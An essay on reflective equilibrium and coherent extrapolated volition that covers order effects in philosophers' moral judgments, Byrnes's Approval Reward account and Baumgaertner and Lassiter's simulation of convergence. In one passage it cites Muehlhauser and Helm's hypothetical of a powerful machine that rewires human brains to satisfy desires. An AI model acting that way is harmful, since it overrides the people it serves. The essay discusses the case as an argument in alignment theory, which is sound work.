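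The order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause a death as a side effect of saving them. This is awkward for reflective equilibrium because an accident of order can change a judgment, and that judgment can change a principle that then influences other cases. The evidence is mixed, however. Order affected philosophers' views on two of the study's three principles, but non-philosophers' views on only the third.

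Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged a pair of trolley-like cases in random order. They also chose between two responses to disasters, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other would have a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise save nobody. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people would die under the first programme. People tend to prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

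Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay didn't reduce the effects of order or wording, and those effects were no smaller for philosophers than for other academics. They were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these issues. Later studies have confirmed these findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

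Fifteen seconds is a short time to reflect, so the failure of the delay proves little. The result for people with stable opinions is harder to dismiss, because many of them had presumably reflected long before the experiment. They may have been wrong to think their views had settled, or their general views may have settled but still left room for the previous question to influence an answer. Either way, a person's sense of having reached equilibrium is not a reliable sign that they have.

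### Denying the conflict

Alexander points out in a footnote that someone may benefit from holding two contradictory ideas. Trivers' hypothesis predicts that this person will deny the contradiction, and so keep both ideas while still appearing consistent. The wish to be consistent normally prompts people to revise their ideas, but here it gives them a reason to explain the conflict away.

Alexander's 2009 post describes a wealthy environmentalist who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV. A reader defended her, arguing that one car makes no noticeable difference and that only collective action can protect the environment. The argument is respectable, but she would also make it if she wanted to keep both the car and the good opinion of other environmentalists. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, she may not be able to tell whether her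 view comes from the argument or from that wish.

There is less evidence for this distortion than for the effects of order and invented reasons. Alexander called it a classic finding that people who want to fool others begin by fooling themselves. Another reader replied that it was a popular hypothesis with very little evidence, partly because it is hard to test.

### The approval of friends and idols

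The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) explains endorsement differently in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns to repeat whatever brings it reward, and calls one kind of reward Approval Reward. People get it when someone they care about is paying attention to them and seems pleased. They also get some of it by imagining what that person would think, so it influences them even when they are alone. Byrnes concludes that people's endorsed desires are mostly the ones that would impress their friends and idols.

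Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire the outdoors and find books embarrassing, Byrnes expects the person to see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. If their friends were bookish, Byrnes would expect the reverse. This doesn't require a special instinct for self-deception, and Byrnes doubts that people have one.

Byrnes also gives approval more power than Alexander does. Alexander's student approves of learning Swahili but is too tired to study. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for months to buy a car can keep going because each deposit brings immediate pride, and perhaps a chance to tell friends about it. The two accounts are compatible if approval is stronger when people can picture an admiring audience. Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis, including its proposal that a group of brain cells produces the reward.

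Byrnes uses this account to compare people with future AI systems. An AI without Approval Reward that wanted to cure cancer would also want to keep wanting it, because that would make a cure more likely. Reflection might show it better ways to reach its goal, but Byrnes expects the goal itself would change very little. In people, endorsed desires can work against urges and transform behaviour. An AI with something like Approval Reward might change even more than people do, since it could probably modify itself more easily. Byrnes thinks today's language models already behave somewhat as if they had this reward, because they learn from human writing, but doesn't know whether that would last as they grew more powerful. If Byrnes is right, the editing Alexander describes depends on a peculiarity of human motivation, and intelligence alone would not produce it.

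### Whether a social origin discredits a value

Philosophers already worried that the judgments people happen to hold depend on accidents of history and personality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is partly why Rawls wanted to start from considered judgments. If Byrnes is right, a strict rule that people must have nothing to gain from a considered judgment would exclude a large share of what they value, because approval is a gain.

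A value can begin as a wish for approval and later become sincere. Many children stop hitting each other because adults disapprove, and only later care that hitting hurts. *Urges vs. Goals*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, also warns against explaining too much by status. People are as bad at researching hospitals for their own health as for their parents' health, and nobody concludes that they are only pretending to want to live. Failing to act on an ideal is therefore poor evidence that the ideal is fake. But *Urges vs. Goals* accepts that some goals are mostly for show. For example, Sheila insists that she wants a job but isn't trying very hard to get one while she lives on loans from her friends.

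Sheila's goal and Bob's fairness may both have begun as ways of keeping other people's good opinion. Without that motive, Bob can still point to a homeless man who would spend ten years in prison for a small theft. But if Sheila's friends no longer cared whether she worked, she might have no reason left to say she wanted to.

Byrnes could reply that people also admire those who give good reasons, so Bob's defence of fairness may itself be an attempt to win approval. That may be true, but any test of a value has to rely on other values the person holds. Bob can at least ask whether he would still defend the homeless man among people who would think less of him for it, much as Alexander tests an urge by varying the context.

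## What this means for extrapolating human values

Bob can only guess how he would judge the two thieves in different company or after years of thought. Extrapolation means working out what someone would want if they had learned, thought or grown more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do this for all of humanity and act on the answers people would agree on.

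Alexander doesn't discuss coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in the essay. He comes closest when he describes seeking reflective equilibrium as "Eliezer's defense of reason and philosophy". An earlier post in his sequence, readers' comments and later writing make the connection more directly. If people have only tendencies, anyone building an AI based on CEV must decide which tendencies it should start from, and can't assume that reflection leads to a single result.

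### Fred and the diamond

In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and decides to take that box, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV applies this idea to everyone. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think for another week and find a simpler way they prefer.

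The clause about the people we wished we were deals with desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but the AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

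Yudkowsky also wants the AI to imagine that people "had grown up farther together". It has to estimate how they would influence one another, because someone who did all their thinking alone in a padded cell would not be exposed to the social forces that make people kinder.

The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results. The AI leaves options open where the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made. It acts only where people's extrapolated wishes support each other. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and consistent preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. People's own wishes also determine which of their desires the AI should count. The AI can even rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

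### What the AI should start from

Suppose Alexander's dieter gives in and eats the cookie. His behaviour and his urge both suggest that he wants cookies, but he would gladly press a button that deleted the urge. Before an AI can help him, it has to determine whether to extrapolate the urge or his wish to be rid of it.

Serving people's desires as they stand could go badly wrong. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an extremely powerful machine that aims to satisfy as many human desires as possible. People's preferences contradict each other, so no possible world could satisfy them all. It might be easier for the machine to rewire everyone's brain so that lying quietly on the ground satisfied them completely. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend starting instead from what people would prefer under better conditions, which is also Yudkowsky's approach.

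A reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* suggested a way to extrapolate human values without inferring goals from behaviour. To the reader, extrapolation meant asking a system what a person wants, where the system is one the person would like to have answer that question. If asked about a strange case, such as what to value if the world turned out to be nothing like we think, the reader would offer a few guesses and then defer to a smarter version of themselves.

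This suits Alexander's account because it doesn't require a hidden preference behind the tendencies. People only need to be able to consider the question and stand by an answer. But another reader imagined a robot that thoughtfully answers that it wants a wiser and kinder version of itself to decide, then goes straight back to shooting blue things. In a further variation, the robot breaks down when anyone asks what it meant. Many people might do little better if they had to specify which smarter version of themselves they trusted.

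The same approach may also make agreement harder to find. One reader thought philosophical intuitions vary much more between people than basic desires do. Nearly everyone wants to eat when hungry, but people who reflect on how much a stranger's hunger matters reach very different conclusions. The reader added that their own philosophical values gave a lot of weight to their basic desires, so the two may be less distinct than they seem.

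### The faction that types the commands

In his post on wanting, liking and approving, Alexander imagines all-powerful machines that act on preferences people type in. He calls this "an ultimate triumph for the ego-syntonic faction of the brain", meaning the part whose desires a person approves of. Typing a command takes almost no effort, so even a weak motive like approval could be enough to bring about everything people now approve of but don't act on.

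One reader was happy with that prospect and would not treat the wanting and liking parts of the brain as moral agents unless they learned to influence how an AI is programmed. But the reader added that their approving side approved of the liking side being happy.

Approval and enjoyment are both really present in the brain, so a designer can't use brain scans, however accurate, to decide which should take priority. A machine that served only approval might fill Alexander's life with soup-kitchen shifts that he neither wants nor enjoys, while one that served only enjoyment might keep him permanently drugged, which would appal him.

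Yudkowsky's AI would let Fred's endorsement decide which of his desires count, and would check for it before working out what those desires recommend. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about such proposals, doubts that endorsement should obviously take priority. Someone may want a colleague to suffer and also want to be rid of that desire. Both are desires, and it takes a further argument to show that a desire about desires should overrule the other. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV that Yudkowsky edited, also leaves open which parts of the self should control which.

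Yudkowsky's choice is easier to defend if the person who endorses the values is wiser than the one who exists today. *Arbital* gives the example of someone who wants to ban green shoes and sincerely believes their motive is kindness. A printout of their emotions would reveal bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would drop the idea. The Swedish survey participants who defended opinions they had never held would also benefit from one. An extrapolated person who knew how joyless a life of pure duty was might also approve of more enjoyment.

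Self-knowledge may not remove every distortion, though. If people's ideals come largely from a wish to impress their friends, as Byrnes suspects, then who they wish they were depends partly on whom their friends would admire. Some people would reject these ideals after learning their origin, and others would keep them. The AI would have to predict who would do which, and it couldn't just assume that an ideal is false because others admire it.

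### Temporary and final equilibrium

In January 2013, a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Alexander and most philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for a temporary state in which a person's judgments fit together. Yudkowsky and many others on the site use it for a final, stable state that a person might reach after considering every possible moral argument. The commenter had assumed the second meaning and misread several posts as a result.

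The final kind of equilibrium is much harder to reach than the one Bob reaches by correcting two sentences, but it also appears in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the standard wide form a person should consider all possible descriptions of morality that might plausibly fit their judgments. Nobody has time to do that, so in practice philosophers also work with the temporary kind.

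The commenter doubted that everyone has exactly one final equilibrium. A person might have several, depending on the order in which they met the arguments, or none, if their views kept changing as they reconsidered the same questions. A reply suggested a more benign source of multiple equilibria. Some judgments are right only if other people share them, such as which side of the road to drive on. It matters little which side a society chooses, as long as everyone uses the same one. Bob's sentencing decisions are different, since a homeless man may spend two years in prison or ten depending on which equilibrium Bob reaches.

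Carlsmith asks what sort of inquiry people are doing in ethics if its end point defines the truth they are looking for. A detective can go wrong because there is a fact about who committed the crime. But if the right values are simply those a person would hold at the end of reflection, nothing outside the process can show that it went wrong.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of tiny flowing mirrors that bounce light between them to compute something no human could understand. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became that being. But he would also become an egoist if he read a novel that turned all its readers into egoists, and he currently hopes not to become one. Reading the novel may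 be part of learning more or a kind of brainwashing.

He could let his present attitudes decide which kinds of reflection to trust, but those attitudes conflict and may be mistaken. They may also vary with the weather, his breakfast or which books he read first, much as Bob's sentences vary with his hunger. Letting his improved attitudes decide is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. A brainwashed person can sincerely approve of the process that changed them, so approval afterwards proves little.

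Yudkowsky was aware of part of this problem. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He says a human helper shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, but he doesn't hold the AI to that limit, because people's present reactions can be badly wrong. Even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and giving them a veto over the future would have been a disaster.

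Alexander's compromise gives people's distant selves more power to prevent things than to demand them. If people's incomprehensibly advanced selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, the AI shouldn't push people to fill their lives with it, but should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. This would keep the galaxy-sized Carlsmith from covering the world in mirrors. It protects the puppies less, because his message about them is a warning, and the rule gives warnings the most weight.

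### Ten agents in their armchairs

Philosophers often assume that careful reflection would lead people to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, tested this with a computer simulation. Ten agents each sort a set of cases into those they accept and those they reject. A case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features, such as YYYN. An agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the fraction of features that may differ from the central case. If the central case is YYYY and the tolerance is a quarter, the principle covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

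Some cases also come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. The agent reaches equilibrium once it has sorted every case and its principle fits them all. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every agent reaches equilibrium.

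A single conflict can lead two agents with the same principle and the same intuition to adopt different principles, even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose both start with YYYN at the centre and a tolerance of a quarter, and both feel that they should accept NYYY. Their principle excludes that case because it differs from the centre in two places. One agent moves its centre to YYYY and the other moves to NYYN. Either change admits NYYY, but the new principles each cover five cases and have only two in common. Bob faces a similar choice when he can repair his sentences by raising one or lowering the other.

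When the ten agents began with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria. When they began with the same principle, they ended up closer together but still tended to drift apart. They drifted further when they had more intuitions, because each intuition could create another conflict that they had to choose how to resolve. Agents that mainly adjusted their tolerance stayed closer together than agents that mainly moved the central case, though some became so strict that they accepted nothing.

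The agents did best when they shared a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features matter, the same number of intuitions, and the order of the cases. They then often ended with few equilibria, and sometimes just one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that agents felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain feature. This helped only when agents had intuitions about at most a tenth of the cases.

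The model is a good demonstration that people can start from the same place, reason flawlessly, and still end up disagreeing, but it is weaker evidence about how far apart real people would end up. Baumgaertner and Lassiter don't let agents reopen a case they have decided, to guarantee that each agent reaches equilibrium. That rule probably makes early choices matter more than they would for Bob, whose story is about reopening two cases.

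The agents also never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who did would agree much more quickly, and the people Yudkowsky imagines are supposed to grow up together. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter also expect influential agents to pull the others towards them. A community could then reach a single equilibrium that depends on who happened to be influential.

### Acting only where wishes agree

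Yudkowsky allowed for extrapolation leaving some questions unsettled. He calls unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle", and both reduce what the AI may do. If they are too great, it should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down. Suppose the AI extrapolates Bob in a thousand ways and nearly every version gives the larger theft the longer sentence, but the versions disagree about the number of years. The disagreement is useful because it shows which part of the question is still open, so the AI could prevent courts from punishing the smaller theft more heavily and let people decide the number of years.

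Carlsmith similarly allows that he can rule out spending his life eating as many bricks as possible, since few plausible versions of himself would want to, even if they disagree about much else. In an example from *Arbital*, almost everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would differ over pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

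*Arbital* also considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could help by working out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depends heavily on how someone explains this to them, the AI can interfere less by doing something simpler, such as letting them choose among all three at once.

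If extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, *Arbital* would treat the method as flawed and recommend looking for a better one. That is reasonable, but it means people's present judgments help decide which extrapolation counts as correct. *Arbital* warns against rejecting and replacing the method many times, because the version that finally passed would probably still have flaws, only ones that nobody could see.

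Doing nothing can favor one side of a moral disagreement. If people's extrapolated views on creating extra happy people diverged, a cautious AI would create none, much as Alexander decides to stay in World A. Someone who thinks those missing lives are an enormous loss would think they had lost the argument by default.

Before he finished the 2004 text, Yudkowsky decided that the rule required so much agreement that it could make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace, and that a strong enough win might be allowed to rewrite that procedure entirely. He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He admitted that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference whether they liked it or not.

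The method of combining people's wishes can matter as much as the wishes. *Arbital* describes a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in one proposal, in which representatives of different views negotiate and a randomly chosen one becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. A 1% chance of that suffering is as bad as the certain loss of the good future's whole value, so the majority might give up nearly everything to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use the lottery as the starting point for negotiations.

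How much people should defer to their extrapolated selves may depend on how firm their views already are. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that people with unsettled values have little to lose from long reflection, while people with firm convictions may lose something they think is worth fighting for. Bob is sure that a thief shouldn't get a longer sentence for being poor, but has no strong opinion on how many years a theft deserves. He could sensibly let a wiser version of himself choose the number of years, but ask for a very good explanation if it wanted to give up the principle.
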